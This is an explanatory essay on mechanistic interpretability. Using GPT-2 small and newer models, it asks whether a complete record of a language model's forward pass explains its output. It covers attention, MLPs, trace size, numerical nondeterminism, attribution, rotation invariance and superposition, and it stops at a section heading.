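# Whether a complete trace of a language model's forward pass explains its computation

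## How a language model computes its next token

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes the probability that each token (a word or word fragment) in a fixed vocabulary comes next. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by running such a program repeatedly. Most of these programs use a 2017 design called the transformer, which multiplies and adds long lists of numbers and applies a few fixed functions to them. A *forward pass* is one run from the input text to the probabilities for the next token. Anyone who has the model's files can record every number computed in a forward pass, and the full record is a *trace*.

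Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal computations of neural networks produce their behaviour. Unusually for a science, its researchers can have every measurement and the exact formula behind each one, and still disagree about how the system works. Whether a complete trace explains a model's output is therefore partly a technical question about what information the numbers contain and partly a philosophical question about what an explanation is. Answering either question requires knowing the parts of the model.

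The dimensions below are those of GPT-2 small, the smallest of the four models that *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) presented. It is old and, by current standards, tiny, but researchers keep using it because its weights are public and its parts are few enough to count. *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* (Raschka, 2025) still recommends it to beginners because it lacks the optimisation tricks that complicate newer designs.

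### From text to vectors

The demonstration notebook of TransformerLens, a library for inspecting language models, runs GPT-2 small on the unfinished sentence "After John and Mary went to the store ...". The obvious next word is "Mary".

Before the model runs, a separate program cuts the text into *tokens*, the units of the model's vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Radford and colleagues built it by starting from the 256 possible values of a byte and merging frequent sequences into single units, so a common word is usually one token and a rare word several. A space belongs to the token that follows it, so "Hello" gets a different number when a space precedes it. In the documentation for Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, "Hello world" becomes 15496 and 995, and the same phrase with a space in front becomes 18435 and 995. The sentence about John and Mary has sixteen tokens, and the notebook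 puts a special start marker before them, which makes seventeen positions.

A token's number is only an index into a table, the *embedding*, which holds a vector (a list of numbers) of length 768 for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 adds a second vector of the same length that depends only on the token's position, because attention (the operation that connects positions) would otherwise treat its inputs as unordered. "John" occurs twice in the example sentence, and both occurrences get the same row of the embedding, so at this stage they differ only in their position vectors.

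From here on, the model keeps one vector of 768 numbers at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the *residual stream* and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. Each component reads from it, computes a result, and adds the result back in. Components only add to the stream, so at any depth the vector is the embedding plus everything added so far. A later component can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

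### What one layer does

GPT-2 small has twelve layers of identical structure, each with its own weights. Write $h$ for the stream as it enters a layer. The layer makes two additions, first the output of its attention part and then the output of its MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron):

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(N(h))$$

$$h_{\text{new}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(N(h'))$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the same update without the $N$. The $N$ stands for *normalisation*, which subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation to keep the numbers in a workable range. Each component reads a normalised copy of the stream, but the stream itself stays un-normalised, as the code in Modular's *Transformer block* shows. After twelve updates, the final vector is the sum of the embedding and twenty-four outputs, two per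 layer.

**Attention** is the only operation that moves information from one position to another. Each layer has twelve *attention heads* working in parallel, and each head has four matrices of its own. Let $x_t$ be the normalised stream at position $t$. Leaving out some constant terms, the head computes three shorter vectors of 64 numbers at every position, named the query, the key and the value:

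$$q_t = W_Q x_t, \qquad k_t = W_K x_t, \qquad v_t = W_V x_t$$

For a given position $t$, the head then takes the dot product of its query with the key at each position $s$ up to and including $t$ (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and sum). It divides each result by 8, the square root of 64, and turns the scores into positive fractions that sum to one. The function that does this last step is the *softmax*, and the fractions are

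$$A_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / 8)}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / 8)}$$

Suppose there are three positions with scores of 3, 1 and 0 after the division. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the fractions are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The head uses them to average the value vectors, and a fourth matrix expands the average back to 768 numbers:

$$\text{output at } t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, v_s$$

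The queries and keys determine which positions the head copies from, and the values and output matrix determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable and that the heads are independent of each other. Standard presentations stack the results of all the heads and multiply them by one large matrix, which is equivalent to each head adding its own output to the stream.

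**The MLP** works on each position by itself. It consists of 3,072 *neurons*, four times the width of the stream; both this figure and the 64 numbers per head are in the configuration that mandliya gives in a tutorial on building GPT-2 from scratch. A neuron has one vector for reading and one for writing. It takes the dot product of its reading vector with the normalised stream, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed curve $\sigma$:

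$$a = \sigma(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b), \qquad \text{output} = a\, w_{\text{out}}$$

The number $a$ is the neuron's activation. GPT-2's curve, called GELU, leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and moves negative ones towards zero. For example, an input of 2 gives about 1.95, and an input of −2 gives about −0.05. The MLP's output is the sum of what all 3,072 neurons write, plus a constant vector. In *Transformers for software engineers* (2022), Nelson Elhage describes what an individual neuron does as almost trivial. An MLP's complexity comes from adding up thousands of these small contributions.

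### From the last vector to a probability

After the twelfth layer the model normalises the stream once more and applies the *unembedding*, which holds a vector of 768 numbers for each token. (GPT-2 reuses the embedding table for this.) The dot product of a token's vector with the final stream is that token's *logit*, its raw score as the next token. A softmax over all 50,257 logits $z$ yields the probabilities:

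$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

For the sentence about the milk, the TransformerLens notebook shows these leading candidates:

| Next token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| " Mary" | 18.09 | 70.07% |
| " the" | 15.38 | 4.67% |
| " John" | 15.35 | 4.54% |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit would not change them. The logit for "Mary" is 2.71 higher than the logit for "the", which makes "Mary" about 15 times as probable, since the exponential of 2.71 is about 15.

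Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, which applies the unembedding directly to the embedding. Such a model predicts the next token from the current token alone, so it can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". It could not favour "Mary" here, because it would make the same prediction for every prompt that ends in "to". The preference for Mary over John has to come from the layers, and at some point an attention head has to carry information about the names to the final position.

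### Weights, activations and repeated passes

The matrices, the neurons' reading and writing vectors, the constants and the embedding table in these formulas are *weights*. Training fixes them, so they are the same for every prompt. Radford and colleagues list 117 million weights for GPT-2 small, but multiplying out the dimensions gives about 124 million. Every other number is an *activation*, which the model computes during the pass and which depends on the prompt. Activations include the stream at each depth, the queries, keys and values, the neurons' outputs, and the logits. The fractions $A_{ts}$ are also activations because they change with the text, although they are often called "attention weights", including in Hugging Face's documentation.

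A forward pass computes logits at every position, but only those at the last position are used to choose the next token. To write a whole answer, a program outside the network chooses a token, often at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The Wolfram Institute's *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* describes writing an essay as repeatedly asking what the next word should be. For the milk sentence, a plain random draw would produce "Mary" about seven times in ten. The rest of the time, the answer would continue differently even though the forward pass was identical. Because no position uses information from later ones, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same from one pass to the next. Software usually stores them, so each new pass only has to process the newest token.

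### How current models differ

Current models are larger. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and 93 layers, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Designers have also changed nearly every part of the architecture. Normalisation now usually skips subtracting the mean. Many models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position instead of adding a position vector at the start, though Kimi K3 does neither. To make attention more efficient, some models share keys and values among several heads, others restrict certain layers to a window of recent tokens, and 69 of Kimi K3's layers use a different attention mechanism. Many models replace the single MLP with several, called experts, and a small routing component that selects a few for each token. The neurons inside are generally gated, which means that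 each one multiplies two values computed from the stream instead of using one.

Even the residual stream has changed in some models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 43 layers and 284 billion weights, carries four streams of 4,096 numbers at each position. If $X$ is the four streams stacked as rows, and $F$ is an attention or MLP part, the update becomes

$$X_{\text{new}} = M X + w^{\top} F(r X)$$

Here $r$ blends the four streams into one input, $w$ distributes the output among them, and $M$ mixes the streams with one another. All three depend partly on the token. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, tested how much the mixing matters by switching it off. This raised the model's perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by only 1.9 per cent in layers 22 to 42, but by 41 per cent in layers 0 to 21. So the streams stay mostly separate in the second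 half of the network, and the simple picture of a vector to which components add their outputs still holds there, with four vectors instead of one. In the first half, the picture has to include the mixing as well.

The arithmetic is still just as well known in newer models. Raschka remarks on how similar in structure the models of 2024 and 2025 are to GPT-2. The newer components have more formulas, and longer ones, but these are as explicit as the old ones.

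### What the formulas leave open

Elhage, then an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, compares understanding a transformer to reverse-engineering a large program without its source code. Programmers write source code in a language meant for people, with names for the quantities and procedures. A compiler translates it into machine instructions, which are often all the user receives. An engineer with the right tools can run these instructions one at a time and inspect every value in memory. The engineer may learn that the program added 1 to the number at a certain address, but not that the number counts failed logins. Elhage writes that a transformer's weights and activations can all be inspected in the same way at each step. He also wants to know the algorithms and the names, in a form that helps people predict what the model will do.

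The comparison with a compiled program makes interpretability look easier than it is in one respect, because a compiled program once had source code that somebody understood. GPT-2's weights came from training rather than from a programmer. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A readable version may exist for only parts of the model, or not at all.

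In the John and Mary example, a patient reader with the trace could check every multiplication that leads to the logit of 18.09. Even with every number and formula available, that reader might still be unable to tell whether the model had kept track of who was holding the milk or had just given a higher score to the name that occurred only once.

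## What a complete trace of one run contains

The trace of GPT-2 small's run on the milk sentence contains every activation but none of the weights. It has millions of numbers, so a model whose whole trace fits in a paragraph is an easier place to start.

### A pass worked by hand

Imagine a model whose stream has two numbers instead of 768. Its only component is a single neuron, with no attention or normalisation, and its vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. Instead of GPT-2's curve, the neuron uses a simpler one called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero.

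The stream starts as (1, 2). The neuron's reading vector is (0.5, 1) and its constant is −1, so the number that enters the curve is

$$0.5 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 - 1 = 1.5$$

ReLU leaves this at 1.5. The neuron's writing vector is (2, −1), so the neuron adds 1.5 × (2, −1) = (3, −1.5) to the stream, which becomes (4, 0.5). The unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. The logits are therefore 4 and 0.5, and the softmax gives A a probability of about 97 per cent.

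The trace of this pass has ten numbers: the neuron's value before the curve and its value after, and two numbers each for the stream before the neuron, the vector the neuron added, the stream afterwards, and the logits. These numbers make the pass easy to explain. Without the neuron, the logits would have been 1 and 2, and B would have been the more likely token, at 73 per cent. The neuron raised A's logit by 3 and lowered B's by 1.5. The explanation is this easy to find only because each of the stream's two coordinates corresponds to one token. Rotating all the vectors together would leave the logits the same, but neither coordinate would then correspond to a token.

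### Counting the numbers in GPT-2 small

TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* runs GPT-2 small on "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog", which comes to ten tokens with the start marker, and prints the name and size of each activation that the library can record. Without the duplicates, every layer produces the following for every token:

| Activation | Numbers |
|---|---|
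| Normalised input to attention | 768 |
| Queries, keys and values | 2,304 |
| Head outputs, before the output matrix | 768 |
| Attention output | 768 |
| Stream after attention | 768 |
| Normalised input to the MLP | 768 |
| Neuron values before the curve | 3,072 |
| Neuron values after the curve | 3,072 |
| MLP output | 768 |
| Stream after the MLP | 768 |
| **Total** | **13,824** |

The twelve layers produce 165,888 numbers per token. The token's embedding, its position vector and their sum add 2,304, the final normalised stream adds 768, and the logits add 50,257. The total is about 219,000 numbers per token, or 2.2 million for the prompt.

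The trace also includes an attention score and an attention fraction for each pair of positions in each head. Ten tokens form 55 pairs in which one position can attend to another or to itself, so 144 heads produce 7,920 scores and as many fractions, about 16,000 numbers in all. This count grows with the square of the prompt's length. At GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens, it is 151 million, or 40 per cent of the trace.

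Even a trace this large omits most of the arithmetic. The model performs roughly 124 million multiplications per token, since nearly every weight multiplies one activation once. The trace holds about one number for every 560 multiplications. It includes the result of each dot product, but not the individual products or running totals. A reader can recompute those because both factors of every product are recorded. A reader could also recompute the entire trace from the ten token numbers and the weights, so the trace saves the work of running the model but, apart from rounding, adds no information to the prompt and the weights.

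In models built like GPT-2, each layer adds 18 numbers per token to the trace for every dimension of the stream. Elhage uses the dimensions of GPT-3, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which give about 21 million numbers per token. GPT-3 has about 1,400 times as many weights as GPT-2 small, but its trace is only about 100 times as long, because the weight matrices grow with the square of the width while the recorded vectors grow in proportion to it. Each recorded number in GPT-3 is therefore the result of far more arithmetic.

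The experts and altered attention in current open models make an exact count harder, but counting the streams alone gives a lower bound. DeepSeek-V4-Flash updates its four streams twice in each layer, which comes to 1.4 million numbers per token. A prompt of 100,000 tokens would produce 141 billion numbers, or about 280 gigabytes at two bytes each, not including queries, keys or neuron activations.

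### How software records the numbers

Collecting a trace takes only a few lines of code. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains that the library places *hook points* at named positions in the model. A hook point normally passes its input on unchanged, but a researcher can attach a function that runs whenever a value arrives. The function can save a copy of the value or, as in patching experiments, return a different one for the rest of the model to use. A single command saves the value at every hook point and returns these values, labelled, with the logits. The residual stream after the sixth layer, for instance, is labelled "blocks.5.hook_resid_post" because the numbering starts at zero.

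Version 3.0 of TransformerLens supports more than 9,000 models. Memory is the main practical limit, so researchers working with large models often save only the activations they need. They can also send their experiments to NDIF, a shared service that runs large open models remotely. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used NDIF to let people without programming experience inspect such models in a web browser.

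The recorded numbers also depend on the code that runs the model. By default, TransformerLens changes GPT-2's weights before running it. It merges the fixed scaling after each normalisation into the next matrix, and it subtracts the mean from each vector that a component adds to the residual stream. The output probabilities stay the same, but many of the intermediate vectors differ from those the original code produces. So the same model and prompt can have two different complete traces, even with perfect arithmetic.

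### Why two runs of the same prompt can differ

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 1 and 0.0016 first, the result rounds down to 1, and so does the result of then adding 0.0027. Most of GPT-2 small's dot products have 768 terms, which can be added in many different orders.

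Yuan and colleagues attribute changes in the order to the scheduling of the many threads that a graphics chip runs in parallel. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post for the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He quotes this explanation and argues that the main cause is batch size. A server handles several users' requests together in a *batch*, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which varies unpredictably from the user's side. A typical forward pass contains no operation whose result depends on which thread finishes first, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip gives exactly the same bits every time.

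Thinking Machines gave a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token. The answers should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company used code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

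The experiments by Yuan and colleagues are compatible with this account, because they varied the batch size and the type and number of chips instead of repeating an identical run. Across twelve such set-ups, one 7-billion-weight reasoning model's score on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

The shifts within a single pass are usually small. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, ran 500 prompts through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one at a time and in batches of 50. The most affected logit moved by 0.28 on average, and the top token changed on 1 per cent of prompts. Across their comparisons, the top token changed mostly where two tokens were nearly tied. A shift of that size is much too small to erase Mary's lead of 2.71 over the next candidate.

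Recording a trace can introduce larger differences. Fast attention programs combine several steps and never write out the full grid of attention fractions, so a researcher who wants the grid needs a slower program. In BF16, the most affected logit differed by an average of 2.08 between the two kinds of program, and Wu and Xu found different top tokens on 8 per cent of prompts. In 32-bit arithmetic, every logit agreed to within 0.0001, which is a good reason to record attention in that format.

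Feeding a finished answer back through the model does not exactly reproduce the original passes either. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the logits from generating text token by token with those from processing the same text all at once. With the standard settings of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, only 53 of 384 pairs matched bit for bit on Llama 3.1 8B. vLLM and a rival program also offer modes for reproducible results. These modes did better on Llama 3.1 8B, where one matched every pair in all of the tests, but they all produced mismatches on Gemma 3 4B.

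Engineers can remove the differences by fixing the order of additions throughout the system. Qin and colleagues built an engine that does this and matched all 5,488 pairs in their tests. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured earlier reproducible modes at 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token. Their own system, which targets differences caused by batching, takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time.

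Nearly all of these differences are in digits that don't affect the chosen token, and a good explanation of the output shouldn't depend on them. But when two tokens are nearly tied, the differences can change which one is chosen. One of the eight answers contained "New York City" partly because of how busy the server was at that moment. A trace of that request would contain the rounded sums, but not the batch size or the order of additions that produced them.

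### Splitting a logit into contributions

Parts of a trace are readable without translating any vector into words. In the worked pass, A's logit of 4 consisted of 1 from the initial stream and 3 from the neuron. GPT-2's logits split up in the same way, because the final stream is a sum of everything the components added. The only obstacle is the last normalisation. The standard deviation it divides by depends on all the components together, but it is a single number in the trace. If a researcher copies it from there and holds it fixed, the logit of token $i$ becomes

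$$z_i = \beta_i + \sum_c \frac{u_i \cdot \bar{c}}{s}$$

Here $c$ is each vector added to the stream at the last position, $\bar{c}$ is that vector with its mean subtracted, $s$ is the standard deviation of the complete stream, and $u_i$ is token $i$'s unembedding vector, including the normalisation's fixed scaling. The constant $\beta_i$ is the same for every prompt. The sum can have one term per head and one per MLP, or a separate term for every neuron.

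According to TransformerLens, the constants roughly follow how common each token is, with values near 7 for "the" and the comma and below −3 for the rarest tokens. The constant is 2.90 for "John" and 1.60 for "Mary", which gives John a 1.30 advantage. Mary's logit was still 2.74 higher than John's in the milk sentence, so the rest of the sum must have favoured Mary by about 4.04.

A component's share of the logit can differ from the effect of removing it, because removing it also changes $s$, which rescales everything else. If the worked pass ended with the newer kind of normalisation, which divides by the root mean square and doesn't subtract the mean, the stream (4, 0.5) would be divided by 2.85. A's logit would then be 1.40, and the neuron's share would be 3 divided by 2.85, or 1.05. Without the neuron, the stream would be (1, 2), its root mean square 1.58, and A's logit 0.63. Removing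 the neuron would therefore lower the logit by 0.77, less than its share of 1.05.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared these two quantities for the attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 texts. The average gap was 49 per cent of the average size of the removal effect. They then briefly retrained the model to work without normalisation, and the gap disappeared. Its predictions became only slightly worse, with a loss of 3.08 against 3.01 for a model given the same amount of extra training with normalisation kept. The shares therefore break down the sum exactly, but in the ordinary GPT-2 small they are a rough guide to what each head contributes.

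Both quantities also measure only what a component adds to the logit directly. An early head might add nothing directly to Mary's logit but still supply the information that a later head needs to raise it.

### Where the heads attend

The attention fractions can also be read directly. TransformerLens runs GPT-2 small on a string of random tokens followed by the same string again. When a token appears again, head 5 in layer 5 attends mostly to the token that followed it the first time. Since the tokens are random, this pattern can't come from the meaning of the words. It is good evidence about where the head copies from, and it fits a simple procedure for continuing repeated text.

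A token can receive most of a head's attention and still contribute little to its output, because value vectors can differ greatly in size. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to one token and 0.1 to another, and their value vectors, after multiplication by the output matrix, are (0.1, 0) and (0, 5). The first token contributes (0.09, 0) and the second contributes (0, 0.5), so most of the output comes from the second token.

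*Contribution Weights* (2026) measures this by multiplying three factors: the attention fraction, the length of the value vector relative to that of the head's whole output, and the cosine of the angle between those two vectors. By that measure, the tokens in the example contribute about 3 and 97 per cent.

The mismatch also occurs in trained models. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) examined BERT, an older language model, and found very large attention fractions on punctuation and on BERT's special markers. For many of these tokens, higher fractions went with shorter vectors, so the head collected little from them. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes the result as close to doing nothing. The fractions have to add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy can put most of its attention on a token whose value vector is nearly zero. Such a token still has some influence, because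 the attention it receives reduces what the head copies from other tokens. Its own value vector wouldn't show this effect.

After the first layer, the stream at "Mary" can also contain information that earlier heads copied from "John" or "After", so a later head that attends to this position may be collecting that information rather than the word "Mary" itself. Whatever the head copies might not affect the logit in question, or another component might cancel it. For reasons like these, the viewer in *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) displays a map of estimated contributions next to the map of attention.

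*X-raying a Transformer Forward Pass*, a post by an independent programmer, shows how easy it is to read too much into attention. For two prompts, the programmer added up the fractions of attention each position received across all layers and heads of a small Qwen model. One prompt led to a correct continuation about Paris, and the other to the wrong capital of Myanmar. The start marker received by far the most attention in both cases, with totals of 166 and 173. The first input had 9 positions and the second had 14, and every available position received some attention. The programmer attributes the error to attention going to the wrong context, partly because more positions received attention in the second case, but that difference only reflects the length of the input. The programmer did not change the attention to see whether the answer would change.

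## Why the intermediate vectors look meaningless

Each logit in the trace corresponds to a token, and each attention fraction corresponds to a pair of positions, so a reader knows what these numbers refer to. The 768 numbers of the residual stream have no such labels. They are hard to interpret for several unrelated reasons, and a change of coordinates would help with only some of those reasons.

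### The coordinates are arbitrary

Take the two-number model from the worked pass and turn every vector in it by 90 degrees anticlockwise, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x):

| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Stream at the start | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) |
| Neuron's reading vector | (0.5, 1) | (−1, 0.5) |
| Neuron's activation | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Neuron's writing vector | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
| Stream at the end | (4, 0.5) | (−0.5, 4) |
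| Unembedding of A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Unembedding of B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Logits of A and B | 4 and 0.5 | 4 and 0.5 |

After the rotation, the neuron still computes (−1) × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 − 1 = 1.5, and the logits are unchanged. But the first number of the final stream used to be A's logit, and now it is −0.5, which is B's logit with its sign reversed.

The same holds for a stream of any width. A rotation is a matrix $R$ with $R^{\top}R = I$, so it preserves dot products:

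$$(Rw) \cdot (Rh) = w^{\top} R^{\top} R\, h = w \cdot h$$

Suppose we apply the same rotation $R$ to the embeddings, the unembedding, and everything the components use to read from or write to the stream. The stream then starts as $Rh$ instead of $h$. Each component gets the same dot products, so its internal activations don't change, and it adds $Ro$ instead of $o$. The sum is $Rh + Ro = R(h + o)$, which is the old stream rotated. This repeats at every layer until the unembedding, where $Ru \cdot Rh = u \cdot h$ gives the same logits.

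Normalisation complicates the proof slightly. A rotation leaves a vector's length unchanged, so dividing by the root mean square before or after rotating gives the same result. But GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the mean and multiplies each coordinate by its own fixed scale, and both operations depend on the choice of coordinates. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) moves them into the weights before rotating, and TransformerLens also moves them into the weights by default. Subtracting the mean only removes the part of the vector that lies along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so the step is unnecessary if the writing matrices never write along that direction.

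All the layers have to share one rotation, because each component reads the sum of everything written before it. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, makes the same point about the embeddings and the output. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so the shared rotation still has 294,528 independent angles. Every choice of angles gives a version of the model with the same outputs but different numbers in its stream.

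*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tested random rotations on a trained model with 200 million weights and the simpler kind of normalisation. The baseline loss was about 3.02, and the rotations changed it by far less than retraining with a different random seed would. So the argument still holds despite the rounding in real computers.

The neuron's activation in the table stayed at 1.5 because the curve acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons receive (1, −1), ReLU turns this into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 90 degrees, it becomes (1, 1), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). A basis is the set of directions along which a vector's coordinates are measured. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis *privileged* when something in the architecture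 makes its directions special, as the curve does for neurons. The stream has no privileged basis in this sense. Neither do a GPT-2 head's queries, keys and values, since the head uses them only in dot products and weighted sums. Each layer of GPT-2 small adds 13,824 numbers per token to the trace, of which 6,144 belong to neurons and the other 7,680 are coordinates in an arbitrary basis.

A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask what a single coordinate means, but it doesn't guarantee an answer.

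### One concept occupies many coordinates

If single coordinates have no meaning, directions might. Interpretability researchers usually use the word *feature* for a property that the model represents, and assume that each feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$ in the stream. When the feature is present with strength $c_i$, the vector includes the term $c_i d_i$. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is roughly the vector for "queen".

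In an arbitrary basis, a unit vector in 768 dimensions has entries of typical size $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.036. A feature with strength 10 therefore shifts each coordinate by only about 0.36 up or down. If 20 other features of the same strength are present in random directions, together they shift each coordinate by about 1.6, which makes the first feature hard to notice in any single coordinate. It is much easier to detect by taking the dot product of the whole vector with the feature's direction, because the feature contributes about 10 to the result and the other 20 together change it by only about 1.6.

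This would be a small obstacle if the directions were known. When they aren't, one can look for those in which the stream varies most. Ashkboos and colleagues rotated the stream to line up with these directions and deleted the coordinates with the least variation, which removed up to a quarter of Llama 2 70B's weights while keeping 99 per cent of its performance on standard tasks. But variation is an imperfect guide to how much a direction affects the output. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, also measured that effect. With a tenth removed from Llama 3.1 8B, this nearly halved the divergence from the original model's predictions, from 0.75 to 0.40.

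Even the right direction may represent something people have no name for. *Toy Models of Superposition* avoids defining features as properties that people understand, because a model that predicts protein structures might use a chemical property that chemists haven't discovered. Its working definition of a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The paper's authors admit that this definition is slightly circular.

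### More features than dimensions

No rotation can separate more than 768 features in a stream of 768 numbers. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that models store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap. Researchers had speculated about this before 2022, when Elhage, Hume and colleagues built small networks in which they could observe it.

Their networks receive a list $x$ of feature strengths, compress it into fewer numbers, and try to recover it:

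$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared errors, weighted by an importance $I_i$ for each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The columns of $W$ are the directions that the network assigns to the features. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features it kept and their arrangement depended on sparsity. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it kept four, in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

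For example, five features can be represented in two dimensions by unit vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring vectors have a dot product of 0.31, and non-neighbouring ones have a dot product of −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the dot products with the five feature vectors are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Adding −0.31 to each and applying ReLU gives 0.69, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The value for feature 1 is too low, but the values for the absent features are correct.

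When features 1 and 3 are both present, their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2, which lies between them. The network then outputs feature 2, which is absent, and misses features 1 and 3. No decoder could distinguish this case from feature 2 alone at strength 0.62, because both produce the same two numbers.

At 90 per cent sparsity, two or more of the five features are present together only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent at 80 per cent sparsity. Storing three extra features can be worth these rare collisions. Without ReLU, every overlap adds to the error, and the network never stores more features than it has dimensions. When only one feature is present, ReLU sets negative overlaps to zero so that they add no error, which is why opposite pairs appear first. With two features and one dimension, the best arrangement switches abruptly from ignoring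 one feature to storing both in opposite directions once sparsity passes a threshold.

Two dimensions are crowded, but there is far more room in 768. Only 768 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another. Suppose instead that every pair may have a dot product of up to 0.2 in either direction, which means angles between about 78 and 102 degrees. Choose the directions one at a time. Each choice rules out only the directions that are too close to it or to its opposite, and these make up a fraction of at most

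$$2\,e^{-768 \times 0.2^2 / 2} \approx \frac{1}{2{,}300{,}000}$$

of all directions. At least 2.3 million therefore fit. A model couldn't use them all at once, since 20 features that each overlapped with another by 0.2 in the same direction would add up to 4, four times the signal from a feature of equal strength. Sparsity is what makes the space usable.

A transformer probably also needs the space, because many neurons have to communicate through the residual stream, as Elhage and colleagues point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Halfway through GPT-2 small, 18,432 neurons have written to the stream and another 18,432 have yet to read from it. Each group has 24 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

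None of this proves that language models use superposition. The toy experiments started with a list of known features, and according to the paper that reports them, it is very unclear which results carry over to real networks. Mixed coordinates alone are weak evidence, because two features in two dimensions will both show up in both coordinates if the axes are at 45 degrees to them. Rotating the axes would give each of those features its own coordinate, but no rotation can do this when there are more features than coordinates. Researchers also dispute whether superposition is the right account of individual neurons.

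If the superposition hypothesis is right, both the weights and the activations become harder to read. In the pentagon, the matrix $W^{\top}W$ connects feature 1 to feature 2 with a strength of 0.31, although nothing in the task relates them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections *interference weights* and consider them a central obstacle to explaining a model in general rather than on one example.

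### The stream is a running sum

A vector from the middle of the network combines the embedding, intermediate results, and material that later components will remove. In the worked pass, the stream favoured token B at the start and token A at the end, and neither vector on its own shows that a neuron caused the change. If one layer adds 5 along some direction and a later layer adds −5, the 5 is present in every vector between them but cancels before the output. Some components may specialise in this kind of removal. The *Mathematical Framework* reports hints of this in neurons whose writing vectors point almost opposite to their reading vectors.

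The same value can also have a larger effect in one layer than in another, because components read a normalised copy of the stream. Suppose a component adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to the stream. If the stream has length 10, its direction turns by 45 degrees. If it has length 100, it turns by less than 6 degrees, and later components receive almost the same input as before. Comparing raw values between layers therefore requires checking the length of the whole vector at each layer.

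### A few enormous numbers

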